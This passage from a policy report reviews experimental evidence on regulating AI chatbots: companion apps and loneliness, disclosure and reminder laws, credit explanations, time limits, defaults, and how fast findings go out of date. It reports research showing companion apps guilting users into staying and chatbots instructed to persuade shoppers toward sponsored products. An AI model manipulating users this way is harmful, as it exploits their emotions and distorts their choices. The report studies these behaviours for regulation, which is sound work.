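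Participants' expectations are harder to rule out as an explanation. Everyone knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and people who make a sacrifice may want to report that it helped them. The lack of any effect on mood is mildly reassuring, because this bias would probably have improved reported mood too.

The trial is also missing the people who matter most for Article 14. Participants had to accept $40 a week to stop using AI, and people who depend on a chatbot are the most likely to refuse. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations.

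### Stopping people from leaving

According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas and colleagues also examined how six major companion apps respond when the user says goodbye, and found that five used emotional appeals. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted that she was about to miss something, and some had the character describe holding her back. These tactics significantly increased engagement when the researchers tested them on a general sample of the public.

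A short experiment can answer this question well because the real decision is also short. A user who has said she is leaving either leaves or stays. The Digital Fairness Act would count staying as a transactional decision, so the result bears directly on whether the appeals distort consumers' choices. A regulator could object to that distortion without showing that anyone became dependent.

An argument under the KIDS Act that relies on this result would still need evidence that staying longer in one session leads to more use a month later, that more use leads to dependence, and that both hold for children. Aggressive dark patterns made people angry in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, and these appeals could similarly backfire if users tire of a character that acts hurt whenever they leave.

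### Why the results conflict

The headline findings from trials of AI companions are that companions reduce loneliness, that they have no effect on it, and that people are less lonely without AI. These findings can all be true because the trials addressed different questions.

| Trial | People assigned to | Compared with | Length | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and OpenAI, 981 adults | A version of ChatGPT | Other versions of ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Small differences between versions |
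| British Columbia, 296 students | A supportive AI friend | A journal, or texting a fellow student | 2 weeks | Only texting a person reduced loneliness |
| Replika, 183 people | A companion app | Word games | 3 weeks | Word games were more habit-forming |
| Deactivation, 625 ChatGPT users | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | 2 weeks, then a follow-up | Slightly less loneliness without AI |

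Timing explains some of the conflict. Li notes in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, the thesis behind the British Columbia trial, that brief conversations with chatbots have immediate benefits but that the effect of daily use was unclear. A chat can make someone feel less lonely that evening without making her less lonely two weeks later, so a trial that asks people how they feel right after the chat will find a benefit, while one that asks after two weeks may not.

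The comparison group matters as much as it did for shopping chatbots. A companion may look better than doing nothing, no better than writing in a journal, and worse than talking to a person. The British Columbia result doesn't show that a rule against companions would make students less lonely, because such a rule would not give every lonely student a stranger to text. The deactivation trial is better evidence on this point because participants found their own replacements for AI. Some asked family members for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues, though 42% of the comments from the two-week group described little or no change in their social lives.

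In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and lonely people may simply talk to a chatbot for longer. The deactivation trial partly tests this. If heavy daily use caused loneliness, stopping should have helped heavy users most, but they benefited no more than others. People who had had an account for longer did benefit more. Neither result is conclusive, because participants reported their own usage and long-standing users may differ in other ways, but the lack of extra benefit for heavy users fits better with loneliness leading to heavy use than with the reverse.

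Finally, the trials used different products. Most people in the MIT and OpenAI trial had never used a companion app, and they talked to a general assistant because the study required it. Zhao and colleagues think their participants were lonelier with AI because it replaced everyday exchanges with other people. If they are right, the main duty in Article 14 doesn't cover the cause, because a chatbot can replace such exchanges, like a teenager asking his uncle how to fix a bicycle, without pretending to be a friend.

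### What long observational studies can add

Observational studies are the best source on how dependence develops because they can follow people who chose a companion for themselves and have used it for a year. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes earlier research as studying separately how people start, how the relationship develops and how it affects them, and sets out to connect these stages. In the standard account of attachment, people become attached to those they find safe and reliable, and a chatbot that is always available and never annoyed fits that description well.

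A survey taken at a single point in time can't establish whether companion use or unhappiness came first. In the French survey of 970 people aged 11 to 17 that Galissaire analyzes, 50% of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all respondents. She points out that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion. If that explained the whole gap, banning companions would leave these teenagers just as unhappy and take away something they had turned to for comfort.

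Repeated surveys give better evidence, because researchers can check whether companion use in March predicts loneliness in June after adjusting for loneliness in March. Metko, in the newsletter *BrainPost*, mentions a long-term study in which people who sought support from chatbots later became lonelier. But an event between surveys may affect both companion use and loneliness. A student whose relationship ends in April may start talking to a companion and also become lonelier, and the surveys would link the two even if the companion had eased the loneliness.

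Researchers can also compare people who began using a companion with similar people who didn't. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) combines these comparisons, based on social media data, with interviews. The comparisons are reliable only if the groups are well matched, and a person's posts may not show the event that led her to download the app. So observational studies can show which users are in trouble and what the trouble looks like, but a regulator needs trials to tell whether a particular feature contributes to it and whether removing that feature would help.

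### Harms too slow or too rare for a trial

People in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. Someone deeply attached to a companion might spend that long with it in an evening. If dependence develops only after months of confiding in a companion every day, the trial would have found almost none even if companions were very harmful. A longer trial would lose more of its participants each month.

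Averages can hide harm to a few people. If a feature raised dependence by two points on the five-point scale for 2% of users and did not affect the rest, the average would rise by only 0.04 points. Scores in the MIT and OpenAI trial had a standard deviation of 0.73 after the first week, so a trial would need about 5,200 people per group to detect that rise reliably, or perhaps half as many after adjusting for each person's starting score. Researchers should therefore also report how many people in each group end up above a worrying level set in advance.

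The outcomes that parents and legislators fear most, such as suicide attempts, are rarer still. Nobody has a good estimate of how often companions contribute to them, so the rates below are assumptions. Suppose a companion doubles the risk of some severe outcome, and the risk is constant through the year. The sample size formula given earlier then requires:

| Yearly risk without the companion | People per group, one-year trial | People per group, four-week trial |
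|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 30,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 306,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 3.1 million |

At the lowest rate, the chance that a case would occur in a four-week trial of 981 people is less than 1% if nobody uses a companion, and about 1.5% if everyone uses one and it doubles the risk. A company could truthfully announce that nobody in its trial had come to serious harm, even if the same doubling would cause 1,000 additional cases a year on a service with 10 million users.

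This complicates the pre-launch risk assessment that Article 14 requires. A new companion has no long-standing users, so a provider can test only the first weeks of use and must infer later effects from those results. Monitoring after launch could catch slower harms, but the exemption for small firms leaves a gap because a small firm can run a companion with many users.

### Who can't be assigned to risk

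A researcher could ask adults who have never used a companion to try one for a month, because the risk to most of them is small and they can decide for themselves. It would be hard to justify assigning a 12-year-old to a companion to see whether he becomes dependent on it. Parental consent solves only part of the problem, because parents often don't know what they would be consenting to. Galissaire reports that 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' estimates put the figure at 26%. Among the children of that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

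The trial results are even harder to apply to people in crisis. An ethics committee will usually insist that researchers exclude them or step in when a conversation turns to suicide. Both precautions are right, but exclusion removes the people most at risk, and intervention gives participants a safer product than real customers get. The trials therefore tend to describe fairly healthy adults. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants were 40 years old on average and showed very little dependence at the start.

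Applying such results to children requires an assumption that is hard to check, and Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

### Experiments that remain possible

The ethical objection is much weaker when participants already use the product and the experiment takes something away.

Researchers could withdraw the product for a while, as Zhao and colleagues did, but a trial with companion users would need more care. Someone attached to a companion may grieve when it disappears, and someone who relies on it at night may be in danger without it, so someone would have to check on the participants. Loneliness could rise in the first week even if users would be better off after three months, so the trial would have to last long enough to distinguish withdrawal effects from lasting benefit. The trial would also miss anyone unwilling to stop. Researchers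 could at least ask people how much money they would want for a month without their companion, and record those who refuse any realistic sum.

A better option for writing rules is to randomize a safer version. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) names memory, mirroring of the user's emotions, humanlike design and constant availability as features that create relationship-like use. A provider could switch off one of these for a random half of its existing users and leave it on for the rest. It could also replace farewells that make users feel guilty with a plain goodbye, or test reminders that the chatbot is not human. The FCA already accepts this kind of comparison in its own trials, and the result would show whether a particular feature causes dependence, which is the question Article 14 raises.

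Such a trial could include minors who already use the service, with their parents' agreement, because the experiment would only reduce their exposure. It would still need safeguards. Roeingh points out, for example, that a companion that forgets past conversations could miss that a child mentioned suicidal thoughts the previous evening. The proposal has a safety exception for this, and a trial should too. The trial should also have a rule, fixed in advance, for moving everyone to the safer version once the evidence is clear.

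A large provider could test a safer version of its companion in a randomized experiment with hundreds of thousands of people, enough in principle to study quite rare outcomes. But the provider has data on conversations and subscriptions, not hospital admissions, and it earns money from use that the safer version might reduce. An independent team would need access to the list of which users got which version and, with users' consent, to health records.

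When nobody will run a trial, a change in a product or a law can serve instead. If the KIDS Act takes effect, companions will lose their memory for 17-year-olds but not for 18-year-olds. Researchers could survey both groups before and after the change. Suppose the share who feel distressed when they can't reach their companion falls from 12% to 8% among the younger group and from 12% to 11% among the older one. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

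(8 − 12) − (11 − 12) = −3 percentage points

The calculation assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. It would be wrong if many 17-year-olds claimed to be 18 or moved to an app that ignored the rules. Article 14 would also change several features at once, so researchers could estimate the effect of the whole package but not of memory alone. A regulator could avoid this by introducing the requirements one at a time, or by randomly choosing which services have to comply first. In either case, researchers have to run the first survey before the law takes effect, because they can't reconstruct afterwards how attached teenagers were to companions that have since changed.

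## Tests of labels, reminders and off switches

Laws meant to limit the harms of chatbots already require companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and some American states also require repeated reminders. Other rules, in force or proposed, require companies to explain automated decisions, limit the time people spend on a product or let users switch features off. Legislators seem to have written most of these rules before anyone had tested them on the products they cover.

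### What the notice laws require

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires chatbot providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) 13 days earlier. According to the law firm Covington, the notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The article does not require reminders. But according to McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*, the Commission warned in its draft guidelines that showing a notice once may not be enough, and suggested periodic reminders where users may become emotionally attached.

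The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, in force since January 2026, and a New York law, in force since November 2025, cover companion chatbots only.

| Law | Who must be told | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Everyone, unless it is obvious | None in the article itself |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors, and anyone if a reasonable person would be misled | Every three hours for known minors, with advice to take a break |
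| New York | All users, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) | Every three hours for all users |

An earlier version of the California bill would have required reminders for all users, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Neither version seems to be based on a trial. In February 2026, when both states' laws were in force, MSUToday (2026) reported that two public health and media researchers were still urging colleagues to study how reminders affect emotional dependence.

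The three-hour interval also limits how many people will see a reminder. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours after school and two more at bedtime would not see a reminder either, if the company counts the two sessions as separate conversations.

### When a notice changes behavior

The clearest evidence that disclosure can change what people do comes from a field experiment on sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), more than 6,200 customers of a financial company got a call from either a salesperson or a voice chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as proficient salespeople when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable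 and less empathetic.

People learned something they didn't know from this notice, at a point when they could still hang up without losing anything. The experiment doesn't show that they were better off, because the offer was the same whether a person or an AI made it. The effect would probably be smaller now that people are used to talking to AI.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that people felt more heard by replies written by an AI than by human ones, but less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. A notice that a chatbot is an AI might therefore weaken attachment in someone who had taken it for a person. But the participants read only single replies, and people who download a companion app already know it is an AI.

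### Whether reminders can hurt

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against mandatory reminders in a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The Independent gives its title as "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky". According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think it is a mistake to expect reminders to do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to.

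They also describe ways a reminder could do harm. Someone who turned to a chatbot because she was lonely may feel worse when it reminds her that it isn't human. Someone who feels safer confiding in a machine may reveal more, and they warn that the law does not protect these disclosures as it protects what people tell a doctor or lawyer (WUWM, 2026). In the most serious case, a user may want to join the chatbot in its own reality. Campos-Castillo says that a young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message, according to UW-Milwaukee.

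The commentary is an opinion paper, and its evidence is indirect. The claim about confiding has the most support. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's only a computer*, had 239 people talk to a virtual interviewer on a screen, telling some that it was automated and others that a person controlled it. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid to reveal things about themselves and showed more sadness. This openness is an advantage in a clinic but a risk in an app whose owner stores the conversation. The claim about distress is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by randomly assigning reminders to users of AI companions.

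An opinion article in Undark (2025), published five months before the commentary, drew the opposite conclusion and called for frequent reminders during conversations instead of one-time notices. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, also recommends repeating the notice several times, especially for vulnerable users, because they are more likely to forget that they are talking to an AI. These are the users whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo most want to spare from reminders.

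The two sides disagree partly about whether vulnerable users forget that they are talking to a program, which researchers could check. A reminder gives users information they lack if they do forget, but it can only affect their mood if they already know and are attached anyway. A companion app could test this by asking a random sample of users, in the third hour of a conversation, whether they are talking to a person or a program.

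A trial of the reminders themselves would have to compare people who get them with people who don't, but New York has made it illegal to withhold them from users of AI companions there. A company could still randomize reminders among adults in California, where the three-hour rule covers only minors. Laestadius wants to know when companies should pause reminders as well as when they should send them, so one group could get none during conversations about loneliness or self-harm. The outcomes would include distress the next day and dependence some months later.

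### Explanations of credit decisions

Another kind of disclosure explains a decision an algorithm has already made. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, including credit scoring. British financial regulation has no such specific rule, but the Consumer Duty requires firms to equip customers to make informed decisions and, where appropriate, to test their communications.

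For the FCA, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested whether explanations help people spot a lender's mistakes. They recruited 8,860 British adults and showed each of them five imaginary credit applications. Participants knew that the lender's algorithm could make errors and earned money for each decision they correctly accepted or challenged. Two decisions were right. The other three were mistaken rejections:

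- The algorithm had used wrong data, recording a debt collection that the applicant's profile showed had never happened.
- It had relied on a single factor, a past debt collection, and ignored an income of £180,000.
- It had left out relevant factors, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see one of four explanations. The comparison group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm. A second group saw only the factors the algorithm had used and how much each mattered. A third group saw a combination of the two, and a fourth also saw the exact rule that had produced the decision.

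| Outcome | List of data | Factors that mattered | Combination | Combination and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 points | −4 points | −7 points |
| Spotted the wrong data | 92% | +2 points | +2 points | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on a single factor | 77% | −6 points | −6 points | −18 points |
| Spotted the missing factors | 51% | −11 points | −15 points | −20 points |
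| Thought the information sufficient | 62% | +12 points | +13 points | +16 points |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 points | +4 points | +4 points |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more able to challenge it but were worse at doing so. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may make the error harder to spot, or that people who are told the rule may check whether the lender followed it rather than whether it is sensible. The second explanation fits the results well, since seeing the exact rule reduced people's performance most when the rule itself was at fault. Customers given the fullest explanation would have been the least likely to notice that the lender's algorithm was flawed.

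The experiment can't show whether any explanation is better than none, because every group received one. The researchers thought that judging a decision with no information would tell them little. Three of the four rejections were wrong, which is probably a far higher share than at a real lender. Someone who challenged every rejection without reading anything would have scored 80%, almost as much as the best group. Participants were more careful, since about 94% accepted the justified rejection. But in a market where most rejections are justified, the ranking of the four explanations could change.

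In the two cases of faulty logic, a decision counted as wrong if it did not match the researchers' prediction of who would miss a payment. Real lenders set their own criteria, and a customer who rightly complains that the lender ignored her income may still not get the loan.

### Chatbot guidance and chatbots that correct biases

The FCA has also tested whether a chatbot could protect consumers by helping them understand their options. In *Money Talks*, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) asked 9,305 British adults to choose a savings account for someone who could put aside £200 a month for a year without needing the money. The right choice among the four accounts on offer was a regular saver. A control group read ordinary questions and answers, a second group could also open a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot. The chatbot was a script of AI-written answers to set questions, not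 a live model.

According to the FCA, 49% of the control group chose correctly. Adding the chatbot made no measurable difference (−1 point), but replacing the text with the chatbot lowered that share by 12 points. Average scores on questions about savings accounts fell by only 2 points, so a test of comprehension alone would have missed most of the harm.

About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance. If those people had guessed among the four accounts and everyone else had done as well as the control group, about 43% would have chosen correctly (0.74 × 49 + 0.26 × 25). About 37% did, so low use probably explains only half of the loss. The rest seems to come from how the chatbot presented the information. As in the government chatbot trial, people who had seen the chatbot were more willing to use one in future. A live model that answered people's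 own questions might do much better, as the FCA says.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) reports an experiment that tested whether advice from a live model can reduce people's biases. The results also bear on whether people rely too much on AI, though the experiment did not test this. In August 2025 the team gave 3,793 British and American adults four problems that tend to trip people up. In one, participants had paid a non-refundable deposit on a hotel meeting room and then found a better room at the library. The deposit should not affect their choice, but people who have paid £300 tend to stick with the hotel more than people who have paid £30.

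One group had no AI, and a second could click to consult a chatbot. A third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. The fourth had the same requirement, but its chatbot asked questions to make people reflect instead of giving them the answer.

The larger deposit raised the share of people staying with the hotel by 29 points in the group with no AI, and by 16 points among people who had to consult the ordinary chatbot. In a similar test of whether people judge a decision by its lucky or unlucky outcome rather than its quality, the effect was 32 points without AI and 10 with it. The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce either bias. When people chose a magazine subscription, the ordinary chatbot seemed to push them toward the more expensive options. In one case, it correctly identified a marketing trick and then recommended the product that the trick favored.

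In the group without AI, 94% finished the study, compared with 70% of those who had to use the ordinary chatbot and 65% of those who had to use the reflective one. The ordinary chatbot group is therefore missing about a quarter of the people who would have stayed without AI. By a rough calculation, dropout alone could explain the hotel result only if the deposit would have swayed those missing people by 67 points, more than twice as much as everyone else. For the other bias, the figure is 96 points, which is hardly possible. So the chatbot probably reduced both biases.

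The dropout rate should also concern regulators who like the idea of a chatbot that makes people think. More than a third of the participants left before the end even though the study was paid, and customers can leave more easily.

### Time limits

In 2023 TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they can pass by entering a passcode. Internal documents about the limit became public in October 2024 because Kentucky officials had badly redacted their complaint against the company. According to NPR and Kentucky Public Radio, average use among teenagers fell in TikTok's tests from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. The documents also listed improving public trust through media coverage as one measure of the tool's success. TikTok said the complaint quoted it selectively and relied on outdated documents.

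An average fall of a minute and a half could reflect a large effect on a few people, and the reports give no margin of error. But TikTok had little reason to understate the benefit of its own safety tool. If a limit that interrupts teenagers after one hour reduces use this little, a reminder that appears after three hours and requires no action will probably do no better.

Limits that people choose for themselves can reduce phone use. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) let a random group of about 2,000 American adults set their own daily limits on their phones. Over 12 weeks, their use of social media and similar apps fell by about 16%. These adults had volunteered for a study of screen time and picked limits that suited them, so a limit that a regulator imposed on everyone would probably reduce use by less.

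The Washington think tank ITIF, which gets some of its funding from technology companies, opposes both mandatory time limits and warning labels. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that most users will click past labels as they do past cookie banners. The evidence on reminders and prompts gives this argument some support. But ITIF prefers optional parental controls, which depend on parents turning them on. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's.

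### Off switches and defaults

An off switch and a protective default can offer the same choice and differ only in what happens to people who do nothing. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 studies and found that making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of about 27 percentage points. Published averages like this are probably too high, as the dispute over nudges showed, and default effects vary widely. But large field trials have found substantial effects, and so did Ofcom's trial on a mock video site.

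This matters for the Digital Fairness Act, which would give adults an off switch rather than a protective default. Suppose turning off autoplay cuts a person's viewing by 20 minutes a day. If 5% of users find and use the switch, average viewing falls by one minute. If autoplay is off unless people turn it on, and 60% leave it off, average viewing falls by 12 minutes. Not all of that reduction would be a benefit, because some of those people like autoplay.

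Removing such features does reduce use. Researchers turned off autoplay for some of 76 American Netflix users, and those users watched less per day and in shorter sessions. In a much larger trial before the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recommended feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, and these users spent substantially less time on both platforms.

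ITIF reads the evidence on feeds differently. When Meta let users switch to a chronological feed in 2023, many stayed with the recommended one, which ITIF takes as proof that they preferred it. Some surely did, but people usually stay with a default whether they like it or not, so a low switching rate could reflect either preference or inertia. Switching rates also depend on the design of the switch. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to make users' choice of feed permanent because its apps kept returning people to the recommended one.

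TikTok's default 60-minute limit barely reduced use. A default works on people who don't bother to act, but a teenager scrolling through a feed is already tapping the screen, and typing a passcode takes only another tap or two. A stronger limit would make the teenager wait or ask a parent.

### Why awareness rises and choices don't

Many people can understand a notice without it changing what they choose. Suppose that 60% of people notice it and 70% of those understand it. Of those who understand, 30% think it bears on their decision, and half of these have an alternative they would rather take. Then 42% of people know what the notice says (0.6 × 0.7), but only about 6% choose differently (0.42 × 0.3 × 0.5). A comprehension test would measure the 42%, although the rule is meant to change choices.

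The later steps explain why similar notices can have different effects. Customers on a sales call cared whether the caller was a chatbot, and they could hang up. Shoppers who saw a "Sponsored" label in the bookshop experiment were more likely to detect the promotion, but by then the chatbot had given them reasons to want the book. A companion user who reads that the chatbot is not human learns nothing new and may have nobody else to talk to.

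A notice can also backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt the listener had been warned. Listeners discounted the advice, but not by enough, and made worse estimates than people who heard no disclosure.

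AI systems could reassure people in a similar way. The Behavioural Insights Team cites research in which people trusted a language model more when it seemed careful and added caveats, even if its answers were inaccurate. A line under every answer saying that the chatbot can make mistakes might therefore make people trust it more. The exact rule in the FCA's experiment may have had the same effect, since a lender that publishes its rule seems honest.

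### How well tested each safeguard is

The table rates each safeguard by whether it has changed behavior, which is a lower bar than making people better off.

| Safeguard | Best test so far | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Protective defaults | Many online and field experiments | Good, though size varies and people can undo the benefit elsewhere |
| Telling people who don't know that they are talking to an AI | Field experiment on sales calls | Good for changing behavior, unclear for welfare |
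| Limits that people set for themselves | Randomized trial with volunteers | Moderate |
| Explanations of AI decisions | Online tests of understanding and of spotting errors | Mixed, and more detail can do harm |
| "Sponsored" labels in chat | Online experiment with real books | Better awareness, little change in choices |
| Prompts after a set time | TikTok's internal tests | Very weak |
| Reminding companion users that the chatbot is not human | No published trial | None |
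| Off switches for engagement features in chatbots | No published trial | None |

Only the companies can easily test the two safeguards that have not had a trial, because the companies control the products and the users' settings. The FCA has started AI Live Testing, in which it works with firms that are trying out AI on their own customers. Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* reports that a second group of firms could begin in April 2026 and that the results will inform the FCA's policy. If the firms randomly assigned the safeguards as well as the AI, the FCA would learn how real customers respond to the safeguards.

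## Whether experiments can keep pace with AI products

The European Commission published its experiment on dark patterns in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which drew on that experiment, may not bind companies until late 2028. The law firm Goodwin (2025) expected the Act to enter into force no earlier than late 2027, and it would apply 12 months after that, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

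| Year | EU consumer law | OpenAI's chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Commission publishes its experiment | ChatGPT launches in November |
| 2023 | Last year that the Fitness Check evaluates | GPT-4 in March |
| 2024 | Fitness Check in October | GPT-4o in May |
| 2025 | Public consultation from July to October | GPT-5 in August |
| 2026 | Proposal in November | GPT-5.5 in April, a newer model called Sol by July |
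| 2027 | Possible entry into force | |
| 2028 | Possible start of application | |

The April date comes from Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). Tunguz (2026) estimates in *The AI Colander* that the average leading model keeps its lead for 41 days. At that pace, the leading model would change about four times during a six-month trial. The 41-day estimate comes from an investor's blog, and a shop that stays with one supplier would see fewer changes because the lead often passes between companies.

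### Where the time goes

Most of the six years between the Commission's study and the likely start of the law is not spent on experiments. Salvi and colleagues ran the bookshop experiment in January and February 2026 and published it in April, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Regulators take longer, but even 18 months, the top of the CMA's range, is only a quarter of those six years.

Paying participants is also fairly cheap. The two-week group in the deactivation trial was offered $80 each to give up AI, which would have cost about $25,000 if everyone had collected. The books and dollars in the bookshop experiment were worth perhaps $6,500, on top of any fee for taking part. Staff time probably costs a regulator much more, and a field experiment adds months of looking for a willing firm. A regulator could therefore afford to repeat an online experiment, but the product may still change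 between the last repetition and the day the rule applies.

### How a result expires

A result about a chatbot can stop being true because the model, its instructions or its users change.

In the bookshop experiment, five models from different companies did about equally well, while an instruction to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. A shop can rewrite such an instruction in an afternoon without telling anyone. A new model may also be more persuasive or more reluctant to manipulate people, but a regulator that records only the model's name would miss changes to the instructions, the changes most likely to invalidate its result.

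Users change more slowly than AI products do. For instance, they are getting used to talking to AI, and this has probably already made the result of the 2019 sales-call experiment out of date.

If each month brings a 5% chance of a change large enough to invalidate an experiment's result, the chance that the result still holds is 74% after six months (0.95⁶), 40% after 18 months and about 2% after six years. Nobody knows the real monthly rate, and it must differ greatly between products. The Commission's experiment still applies fairly well because companies still hide terms behind small menus.

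### When the shopping agent's model changes

The clearest measurements of how quickly experimental results go out of date come from tests on AI agents that shop for people. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock shop where an agent picks one of eight products. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and tags such as "sponsored" to measure how much each affected the agent's choice.

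While researchers were writing a paper on how AI models choose products, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version. The researchers repeated some of the tests with the same catalog, and the best-selling lamp and the best-selling toilet paper both changed. One fitness watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share. The preview version had been slightly less likely to pick a product in the top row than an identical one in the bottom row. The finished version preferred the top row, with odds about 80% higher.

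Results also changed without a new version. When the researchers ran the same test in August and September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved almost identically both times, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew from 41% higher odds to 93% higher.

Some findings held across all three models:

| Tag on a product with a 10% chance of selection | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
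|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall pick", the platform's endorsement | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

A later poster by Besbes and colleagues, which covers newer models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, reports effects in the same directions. A regulator could therefore predict with some confidence that agents will slightly avoid products labelled as sponsored and strongly favor those the platform endorses. It could not predict which product they will buy, or how far a seller could raise its price after reaching the top row. Moving to the top row was worth about as much as halving the price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only about as much as a 17% price cut with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

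Sellers also adapt to the model. When an AI rewrote one product's description, the product's market share rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, although three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference. A description that suits one model may not help with its successor, so sellers will keep rewriting, and a test of last year's market becomes less accurate even if the agent stays the same.

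### What survives a change of model

Those tests involved no people, but they suggest how to read experiments that do. The 61.2% figure for the persuasive bookshop chatbot comes from five models, one set of instructions and one catalog. The finding that people rarely notice steering has held up with newer models, appearing with GPT-4 in a study published in January 2024 and again with the leading models of 2026. Evidence that disclosure works poorly goes back further, to the 2005 coin-jar experiment, in which people discounted biased advice too little.

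Findings about people do not always last, however. The credit card researchers thought they had found a psychological anchor and repeated the result several times, but still predicted real payments wrongly. Findings about what people believe about AI will change as AI becomes more familiar. Findings that depend on people's limited time and attention, such as the effect of defaults, are the safest to rely on, especially when field experiments agree.

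Changes in AI models affect how a rule should be worded. A ban on instructing a chatbot to favor paid products would remain relevant when the model changes, while a list of forbidden phrases would depend on the wording this year's models use.

### Reusable mock chatbots and standing panels

A regulator could keep a mock shop or companion app ready and connect each new model to it. Besbes and colleagues have published their software, and their study shows that researchers can repeat such tests within weeks. For tests with human participants, the regulator could approve the design, ethics and analysis once and then repeat only the fieldwork.

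Detecting a change in an effect takes more people than detecting the effect itself. If a regulator repeated the bookshop comparison between a neutral and a persuasive chatbot to see whether the 34-point difference had changed, it could reliably detect only a change of 13 points or more with about 400 people per group in each run. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 680 people per group in each run.

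A standing panel, whose members agree to take part repeatedly, would save recruitment time and let researchers follow users of AI companions for months. But people who have learned that a mock shop was steering them will look for it next time, making them less like ordinary customers. The regulator would have to keep replacing members and compare experienced members with new ones. A permanent panel is also an easier target for AI agents posing as participants.

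### Testing many remedies at once

If a regulator has eight candidate warnings, one trial can compare them all against a single control group, much as the FCA did with insurance renewal notices.

Running one trial with nine groups instead of eight separate two-group trials saves mostly time. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes 1,560 people per group, so the separate trials would need about 25,000 people and the single trial about 14,000. But correcting for eight comparisons in the single trial raises the number needed to about 2,540 per group, or nearly 23,000 in total.

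Choosing the winner also exaggerates its effect. If all eight warnings are equally good and each group has 1,000 people, luck alone will make the highest-scoring one appear about 2.2 points better than it is. The regulator should therefore test the winner again on new people before using its estimated effect in an impact assessment.

### AI models as simulated participants

The fastest proposed method replaces human participants with language models. A researcher describes a participant to the model, shows it the warning or the sales pitch, and asks what that person would do. Researchers can collect thousands of these answers in hours.

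Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) had three language models repeat 156 published psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced about three quarters of the main effects but usually made them too large. They also found significant effects in about three quarters of the cases where the original study had found none, which makes them useless for screening remedies. If 20 of 100 candidate remedies work, and three quarters of both the effective and the ineffective ones pass the simulation, 15 good remedies and 60 bad ones will pass. A fifth of the remedies that pass will work, the same share as before the test.

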